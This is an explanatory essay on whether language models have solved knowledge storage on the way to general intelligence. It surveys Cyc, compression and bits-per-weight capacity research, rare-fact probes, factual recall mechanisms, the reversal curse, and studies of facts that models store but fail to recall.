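# Whether deep learning has solved knowledge storage for general intelligence, and what remains open about reasoning and unguided action

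## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about what today's systems lack. A common answer is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has already solved knowledge storage. On this view, a large language model holds more of what people have written than any one person could, and the remaining problems are reasoning, planning and acting without instructions.

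That answer rests on four premises, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. Pretrained models store most of the knowledge that people have recorded.
2. They store it in a usable form.
3. Retrieving knowledge is different from reasoning with it.
4. General intelligence also needs reasoning, planning and unguided action, and present models lack these.

The conclusion depends on all four. If models hold facts that they cannot produce when needed to answer a question, storage is not solved. If retrieval and reasoning are the same process at different strengths, it makes little sense to say that the field has completed one and barely begun the other.

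### Language models, weights and agents

A language model is a statistical model of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models take enormous bodies of human writing, break them into words and estimate how probable long sequences of words are, which lets them predict what comes next. More precisely, they break text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The probability a model gives to a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ..., where each factor is the predicted probability of one token given any tokens before it. To write, the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

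The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers inside the network. A small modern model has several billion of them. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Shorter stages of post-training then shape how the model responds, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

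Stored knowledge is the information a model can use from its weights to answer questions, without a search engine or a document. Pasting a document into the context window, the text that the model can process at once, does not change the weights.

An agent is a model running in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a code editor, receives the result and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. "Unguided action" can mean that an agent needs no step-by-step direction once someone has given it a goal, or that it finds worthwhile goals by itself, which is a much stronger requirement.

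### Why storage used to be the hard part

For decades, knowledge storage held up progress on everything else. Expert systems, which dominated applied AI in the 1980s, imitated specialists by applying if-then rules that people had to write. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on such systems, traces the difficulty to an early chemistry program called DENDRAL. Its first version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function named WEIGHT, which returned 12 for the letter C, so a programmer had to change the function for each new element or isotope. The difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into a program became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

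Common sense was harder to collect, because no expert had ever written it down. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to enter it by hand, and *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains why he saw no alternative. To work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," a program must already have some facts about police and demonstrators. A program therefore needed common sense before it could learn from reading, which was the obvious way to acquire it. Lenat also thought books would be little help because they leave out facts such as "You have to be awake to eat", which would confuse or insult a reader. He ruled out statistics too, because how often words occur together does not settle what "they" refers to.

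By 1995 Lenat's team had spent a person-century entering about a million axioms. They hoped this would be enough for Cyc to gather the rest through language understanding and machine learning. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe the routine. A specialist would take a sentence about a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head it is. The answer is that horses have heads and barns do not. The specialist would generalize this to animals, translate it into formal logic and check for conflicts with what Cyc already contained. Four decades and 2,000 person-years of this work produced tens of millions of assertions. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also writes, in a passage that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary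 for Cyc*, that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough into learning by reading, which never came.

Language models took the statistical route that Lenat had dismissed. They pick up facts in bulk as a by-product of predicting text, so nobody has to enter axioms by hand. The strongest reason to call storage solved is that this bottleneck is gone.

Cyc also shows how a system can separate knowledge from reasoning. Its assertions sat in a knowledge base, and more than 1,100 separate programs drew inferences from them. Cyc could infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, though nobody had entered the answer. The two parts could also fail separately. Lenat reports in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and lost nothing. A neural network's design has no such division, because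 the same weights take part in both retrieval and reasoning.

### Four things "storage solved" can mean

Even apart from reasoning, a system must do several things to store knowledge well, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

- Holding facts. The weights contain the fact, and the model completes it in a setting like the one it came from. Given "The capital of Australia is", the model continues with "Canberra".
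- Recalling facts. The model produces the fact when the question comes in other words or from the other direction, such as "Which country has its seat of government in Canberra?"
- Knowing which facts are missing. Asked for the name of a village mayor who appears nowhere in its training text, the model replies that it does not know. A confident invented name is a hallucination.
- Adding facts. The village elects a new mayor, the model learns of it once, and from then on it has the name, with nothing else lost. Doing this continually after training, for skills as well as facts, is continual learning.

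Lenat and Marcus separate similar requirements in their list of sixteen things that a trustworthy general AI should be able to do. Broad knowledge, an accurate picture of what the system does and does not know, and the capacity to take in new information and revise earlier answers are separate entries. Their examples of failures by ChatGPT in 2023 show that a system can have one of these abilities and lack another. The chatbot told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play. It evidently held the fact but could not use it to answer a differently worded question. In another case, a physician asked for the source of a surprising answer and got a reference to a nonexistent article, which named a real journal and people who had published in it. Because these models are old, the examples are more useful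 for telling the failures apart than for judging how common they are now.

Most people who call storage solved mean that models can hold facts, and perhaps recall them. Adding new facts is a separate ability, and several prominent researchers consider it one of the most important still missing.

### Who makes the claim

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, gives the bluntest version of the claim in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that a trained network is "a kind of database", and a static one, since its parameters stay frozen after training, so it can only be used for retrieval. This database holds programs as well as facts. If a user asks a model how to sort a list in Python and tells it to answer like a pirate, then on Chollet's account the model looks up a piece of knowledge, then looks up a program for changing style and runs it. He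 thinks models lack the ability to write new programs for situations unlike the training data. He therefore counts as storage a good deal of what other people would call reasoning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs AMI Labs, concedes less. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble paraphrases him as granting that language models can accumulate and retrieve declarative knowledge, meaning facts that can be stated in words. Gamble interviewed him as an investor, and her firm has a stake in AMI Labs. Asked whether these models will lead to human-level intelligence, LeCun answered "Absolutely no", arguing that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He also holds that much of human knowledge has nothing to do with language. If he is right, a model could store everything ever written and still lack much of what a four-year-old has learned by looking. For this reason,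 the first premise covers only recorded knowledge.

In *Science* in March 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people draw on what others have learned. A market price is a lossy summary of more economic detail than any buyer could follow, and a model is a similarly lossy summary of a mass of text. They wrote that people, by contrast, act on a changing world, revise their models of it and "design novel goals". Shalizi (2025) described language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, again called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

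This view supports the first half of the claim but is hard to reconcile with the second. Saying that models "still lack" planning suggests that they are unfinished minds. Farrell and his co-authors think a language model is no more an unfinished mind than a card catalog is, and that making it larger will not turn it into a mind. They allow that some other artificial system might one day have the human capacities, since brains have them.

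Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks large models will be a key component of AGI and questions only whether they will be all of it. By his standard, AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the kind of invention that produced general relativity. In a Davos conversation published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he guessed that one or two big breakthroughs were still to come. He named continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He said that a technique for changing the model itself as it gains experience "has not been cracked yet". A few months later he added consistency to the list. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him calling current systems "jagged intelligences",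 because they can be brilliant on one wording of a question and fail at something elementary on another.

Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI faster than he has changed his list. At Davos in January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" a few months later. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected it in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, and adds that he had acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and Lenat's co-author on the Cyc paper, accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but sides with the slower forecast and expects no AGI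 this decade.

Hassabis's list includes continual learning and memory, which concern adding and keeping knowledge, so it does not separate storage from reasoning and unguided action as the claim does. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025), a forum essay with an extreme version of the fourth premise, has the same overlap. It lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. One commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 model had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests. That result surely counts as some progress on generalization, which makes "no progress" hard to defend, although the reply does not address continual learning.

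### The view that the split is artificial

Other researchers doubt that storing knowledge and reasoning can be separated as the claim requires. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat them as two ends of a continuum, with most tasks needing some of each. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as structured transformation of given information and holds that in language models it emerges implicitly from large-scale training on text. By that definition, even the library comparison allows for some reasoning, since Farrell and colleagues say that models reorganize and reconstruct what they summarize.

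The line between storing knowledge and reasoning was also blurred in Cyc. Its builders would have needed around a hundred million statements to record which of the 10,000 most common types of living things are distinct from which others. To save labor, they entered one rule about the Linnaean classification instead. Cyc could then work out that a moose is not a mouse, so whether to store such a fact or derive it was a question of engineering efficiency.

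Experiments also suggest that pretraining produces more than a store of knowledge. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares base models with versions trained to write out long reasoning. For versions trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, the paper concludes that the base model supplies the underlying ability and the extra training mostly teaches when to use it.

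Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used only two tokens to bring out reasoning in Olmo-3-7B, an open base model. They began each answer with a period and paragraph break, followed by the word "Okay", without changing any weights or telling the model to reason. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

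That result is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining only stores facts. But "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, or worked-through solutions, in a late portion of Olmo's training text. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that text and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised its score to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the swap. Olmo had evidently learned when to reason by training on documents full of reasoning, so the experiment gives less evidence about what ordinary prose alone would teach. Still, starting with "Okay" already helped before the model reached that late portion, so the worked solutions cannot be the whole explanation.

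Pretraining seems to teach reasoning slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning already present in the base model, though long runs can extend it. But it finds that, with current training methods, even the simplest two-hop reasoning begins to emerge only at about eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of text. A two-hop question, such as "Where was the author of this book born?", requires linking two facts.

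## How training compresses text into a model's weights

Facts enter a model's weights because they improve its predictions, and the theory of data compression describes this process exactly. Because the theory gives each stored fact a value in bits, researchers can ask how many facts a network of a given size will hold.

### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

A lossless compression program rewrites a file in fewer bits so that another program can restore the original exactly. It uses short codes for common symbols and long codes for rare ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the ideal code for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, encoding that token takes 1 bit, while a probability of 1/1024 means it takes 10 bits, since 1024 is 2¹⁰.

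Training reduces a number called the loss. The loss on a token is the same −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. (Software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) Lowering the loss by one bit per token therefore shortens the compressed text by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, one of which is "Canberra", and is predicting the token after "The capital of Australia is". An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, so encoding "Canberra" takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned to expect an Australian city, but not which one, might divide its probability evenly among eight candidates, which reduces this to 3 bits. Once the weights contain the fact, encoding the token takes almost zero bits.

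Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns such predictions into a compressed file. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible token, with widths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that comes next in the text, divides that piece in the same way using the model's next predictions, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the last piece is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the text, and the compressed file is a binary number inside that piece. A narrower piece takes more digits to specify. To decompress the file, another computer runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and at each step picks the token whose piece contains the number.

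*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size. The standard program gzip compressed them to 32.3%, and the stronger LZMA2 to 23.0%. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model had already seen some of this text. But it also compressed fragments of photographs better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, although it was trained on text.

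Those figures leave out the model itself. Decompressing the file requires a copy of Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, to recover 1 gigabyte of text. With the model included, the compressed Wikipedia text is about 140 times the size of the original (14,008%). The researchers also trained a network with 3.2 million weights on the first tenth of the same text. It compressed the text to 17.7% of its original size, weights included, which beat both standard programs. A large model saves more space than it takes up only when it compresses a very large amount of text. Pretraining does use that much, often trillions of tokens.

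Pretraining a model also differs from compressing a file in that nobody keeps the codes that would restore the text. Only the weights remain, and they hold whatever made the codes short. A language model is therefore a lossy form of compression, like a JPEG image, which raises the question of how much of the text it retains.

### How many bits the weights hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this in 2024, in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They used facts about invented people, because nobody can say how many bits of knowledge real text contains. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, then wrote these facts in English sentences with varied wording. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each birth date carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers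 and two pronouns bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. Because the choices were random, no rule could describe them in fewer bits.

They trained models with between one million and half a billion weights, or parameters, on these biographies, then added up the loss on the words that carried the facts. A model that predicts a birth date with certainty counts as storing all 16 bits. One that has narrowed it down to two equally likely dates counts as storing 15. At their best, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, whether the network was deep or shallow, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, half a billion weights can store the facts for about 20 million people.

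This capacity depends on repetition. The models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Capacity also fell when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much junk as useful text. At 100 appearances per fact, the models could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half.

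Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and a model can predict the string only by memorizing it. As the researchers added more strings, the number of bits the model memorized rose to a ceiling, which was higher for larger models. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the ceiling by only 9%.

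A low loss on real text does not prove that a model has memorized anything, because the model may be able to predict a passage it has never seen. For example, a model that can add will correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data. To separate memorization from generalization, Morris and colleagues used a second model as a reference for what is predictable in general. They counted the bits needed to encode a passage with the reference model alone, then subtracted the bits needed with both models. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 150 with both, the trained model has memorized 50 bits about it.

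The figure of 3.6 bits measures raw capacity for exact strings. The figure of 2 bits counts only facts, which appeared in the training text in many different wordings and which the models could produce in answer to questions after some further training. The models in the biography experiments presumably also used some of their capacity to learn English sentences.

That cannot be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with random contents and no sentences around them. They still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on all but their smallest sets of facts. They required a model to get every fact right, whereas Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial information, which may explain some of the gap. They mainly found that the width a network needs grows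 only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this leaves out the table in which a network keeps a row of numbers for each token, and that table contained 99% of the weights in their largest test, which had 49,920 facts.

At 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which together contain at most 20.5 billion words by their count. The exact wording of these sources would not fit, because even at Chinchilla's rate of compression it would take something like 80 billion bits.

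Their comparison supports the idea that a fairly small model could hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts. But it relies on their unmeasured estimate that such text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. It also assumes that every fact appears often enough in training, and most facts do not.

### Why frequent facts stay and rare ones disappear

A model that has stored a 16-bit birth date reduces its loss by up to 16 bits each time that date appears in the training text. A president's birth date may appear many thousands of times, and a village mayor's only once. Since the weights have limited room and training reduces the total loss, training favors storing the president's date. Each appearance also shifts the weights only slightly, and later text can undo the shift if nothing reinforces it.

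*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when they were larger and when a passage occurred more often in the data.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the references were real. One of the researchers had co-founded that service, but the other four checked a sample by hand and found no fabricated references that it had accepted.

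The quality of the references rose with the logarithm of the model's size and the logarithm of the number of works on the topic. These two numbers accounted for 60% of the variation across 16 open models. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The real papers that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

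Smith and colleagues explain this pattern by interference. A network must represent far more facts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's representation, and a larger network reduces the interference. The model recalls a fact only if its representation is strong enough to stand out from the interference. Otherwise, the model still writes something in the right format. Qwen3 8B included an author named Smith in its references on all 24 topics. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

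Making models larger is an inefficient way to fix this. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. By the researchers' formula, a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the second topic. That estimate extrapolates far from models of at most 405 billion weights, and the researchers could not vary the training data to confirm that frequency is the cause. But if it is even roughly right, giving a model a search engine makes more sense than training it to hold every obscure fact.

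### Facts that cannot be compressed and skills that can

If rare facts take up room, the number of them that a model can produce should give some idea of its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, turned this into a test using facts that a model cannot work out from anything else. For example, other facts about a university do not reveal that it opened in 1923. If the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning cannot reduce that by much.

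The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not write hard questions about facts it lacked, so Li took most of the hard ones from databases. Many ask when a museum, bridge or town was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and, as evidence, a real paper, system or colleague. Six models, from a very small one to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that none of the six answered correctly went into tier 7.

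Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). GPT-5.5 Pro did best among the closed models in the main comparison, with an average of 83% across the tiers. Even the strongest models correctly answered only 22% to 28% of the questions in tier 7, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored about 2 points higher on average, but no higher in tier 7.

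A model apparently needs to see a fact itself repeated to learn it, so a subject's fame helps with some facts and not others. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. People often mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. The founding years of journals were easier than the journals' fame would suggest, perhaps because every citation to an article repeats the journal's name alongside a date.

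Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models knew hardly more rare facts than older ones of the same size, and the small difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On tests that demand more reasoning, scores at a given size rose quickly:

| Test | What it asks for | Open models compared | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
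|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Rare facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam answers in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam answers, with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers to graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |

The scores for the last four tests come from the models' developers, and ten models is a small sample for SimpleQA. Still, scores on the two tests of plain fact barely changed, while scores on the test that requires the most reasoning changed fastest.

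A network can compress data much further when a simple rule generates it. A table of all the sums of two six-digit numbers would have hundreds of billions of entries, but a few lines of code can reproduce it. Better training methods can help a small network find such rules and so do what once took a much larger one. A table of founding years has no such rule, so each entry takes about 9 bits to store however good the training is.

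This supports the view that storage and reasoning are separate problems. Facts and skills share the same weights, but model size and better training affect them differently. Today's models are not necessarily full. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights has room for the founding years of more than a billion towns. It misses a particular town's founding year because other text competes for the space. Developers could probably teach it more rare facts by repeating them more often, but they may see little commercial reason to.

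Li's test should be treated with some caution. He is its only author, and he has written that AI agents produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review before he posted the first version in April 2026. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran that version and found that the code did not score answers the way the paper described. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion.

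Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised version, which produced the results above, simplifies the scoring and leaves out 89 doubtful questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The revised version gives a model zero whether it declines to answer or lacks the fact, so it underrates cautious models.

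The finding about time is much more robust than these estimates of size. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it with adjustments for each developer and model family, without the open models that had set the tiers, and under both scoring methods. In every case, the trend stayed close to zero and far below the rate at which skills had improved.

### Whether a compressed copy is only a blurred one

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about one bit for every 520 training tokens. Critics can object that such lossy compression makes a language model a blurred photocopy of the internet, with plausible guesses in place of the lost detail. The repeated copies of *Polyarchy* seem to fit this description well.

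A common argument is that a model can compress text this much only by finding regularities in it. Blurring a photograph only requires averaging neighboring pixels, but to predict the result of a sum it has not seen, a model needs some way to add. Similarly, a page of physics is easier to predict with some grasp of the physics. The less room a model has for each passage, the more it gains from patterns that apply to many passages.

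Morris and colleagues observed this shift in models trained on ordinary web text. The models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they held less about each training passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. The researchers also tested whether models could continue a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets could do this for every training passage. Models trained on the largest datasets did it about as often for passages outside the training data as for passages inside it, so they must have been predicting the continuations instead of recalling them. However, the researchers had removed duplicates from the data, and Carlini and colleagues' results show that a model may still hold often-repeated passages word for word.

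Something similar happens with facts. Basareh and colleagues built some of their sets so that certain facts followed from others. For instance, if a was a sibling of b, then b was a sibling of a. Networks needed less width to memorize these sets than random ones, which suggests that they had learned the rule instead of storing every fact separately. Cyc's rule about species saved its builders labor in the same way. The networks needed less width only after an extensive search for the best training settings. With the lighter tuning common in earlier studies, they needed as much width for the structured facts as for the random ones.

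A good compressor must find regularities, but they need not be useful beyond the text it trained on. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but made image data about twice as large. Chinchilla, a far larger model trained on more varied text, compressed the same images to about half their size.

Learning regularities also helps little with facts that follow no rule, and for those the comparison with a blurred copy is fair. On Li's test, models gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals, but the rate reached 37% to 47% on questions about founding years, where almost any four-digit number looks plausible.

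## How a stored fact is recalled, and why recall fails

The correct answer to "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is Oasis. If a model gets this wrong, its weights may lack the fact, or they may store it in a form that the model does not recall when asked this way. An ordinary test score counts both as the same error, although only the first is a failure of storage.

### From the question to the answer

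Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step then changes each vector separately.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues argued that the feed-forward step works much like a lookup table. Leaving out minor terms, it adds the following sum to a token's vector x:

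f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + ...

The keys k and the values v are vectors made of the network's weights. The product x · k is a single number, which is large when the token's vector x and the key point in similar directions. The function f turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero. When a key matches x, the network therefore adds that key's value to x, and it adds more of the value when the match is closer. Geva's team collected the passages that most strongly activated individual keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Keys in the lower layers tended to match passages with similar wording, such as those ending in "substitutes", while many in the upper layers matched passages on the same topic, such as television shows.

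Later experiments suggest how a model would answer the Boardwalk question. Early attention steps combine "Boardwalk" with "club", so the vector at the end of the name represents a music venue rather than a seaside promenade. In the early and middle layers, matching keys add what the weights store about the venue: it was in Manchester, bands played there and, if the weights link the two in this direction, Oasis made its debut there. Meanwhile, the last position, where the model will predict the answer, receives through attention the information that the question asks for a band. In later layers, attention at that position picks out the attribute that fits, and the model writes "Oasis".

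Some of the evidence for this account comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, incomplete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completed with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered correctly. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original vector at one token and one layer, and measured how much this raised the probability of "Seattle". Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward steps.

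Geva and other colleagues traced the rest of the recall process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They blocked attention between chosen positions and observed when the answer disappeared. Information about what the question asked reached the last position first, and information about the subject followed in later layers. Some attention weights also stored links between subjects and attributes, so the feed-forward layers are not the only place a model stores facts.

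Other researchers doubt that facts are stored where this kind of tracing locates them. Meng's team had used their results to choose which weights to edit, and they could make a model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where tracing located a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Editing a layer can evidently override a fact that is not stored there. *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* (2025) reported that for many facts, different wordings of a question activated different neurons. There is good evidence for the general route from subject to answer, at least in the small models that these researchers studied, but not for the idea that each fact is stored in one place in the network.

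### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it further to answer questions about half of them, such as where a person was born, and tested it on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost word for word but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly.

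Accuracy rose above 95% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' vectors to find out why. If a person's employer always comes after the same birth date, city and university, the model can learn to predict the employer from that whole sequence, and the name alone does not retrieve it. When the order varies, only the name reliably comes before every fact, so training attaches the facts to the name. In terms of the lookup table, the keys then match the name instead of a passage.

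Further training on questions did not enable the model to reliably recall facts it had learned in a single wording. But when some people's biographies were written in several ways, the model also became better at answering questions about people with only one biography. It had apparently learned to associate facts with names more generally. Ordinary web text describes famous subjects in many different ways. Facts about a town that appears in only one database entry, copied word for word to a hundred websites, may be much harder to recall than the number of copies suggests.

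### The reversal curse

Varying the wording does not help if the two halves of a fact always appear in the same order. Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one.

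The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually couldn't identify her son when given her name.

The training procedure explains the difference. Training on a sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk raises the probability of "Boardwalk" after "Oasis". It does not directly raise the probability of "Oasis" after "Boardwalk", because the model never had to predict the band from the venue. A person who learns the fact in one order can usually recall it in the other. The models had the necessary logic, since they could reverse a fact when it was in the context window. They failed only when they had to recall the fact from their weights.

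### How much the best models hold but cannot recall

The experiments with invented facts prove that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, but they do not show how often this happens in large models trained on real text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They defined both storage and recall by the answers a model gives, because they could not inspect the weights of the closed models and considered it an open question whether inspecting weights can reliably show if a model holds a fact.

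Their 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. According to one article, three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to Paterson's name and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. To test recall, they asked the model four questions without giving it the article. In two of them, worded differently, they asked for the bassist, and in the other two they reversed the question, giving Paterson's name and asking for the band.

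A model answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A model counts as encoding a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, and as knowing it if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers measured encoding only without written reasoning, so that a model could not work out a fact it lacked. They measured recall both with and without written reasoning.

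The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Failures to recall an encoded fact made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and the share was larger in stronger models.

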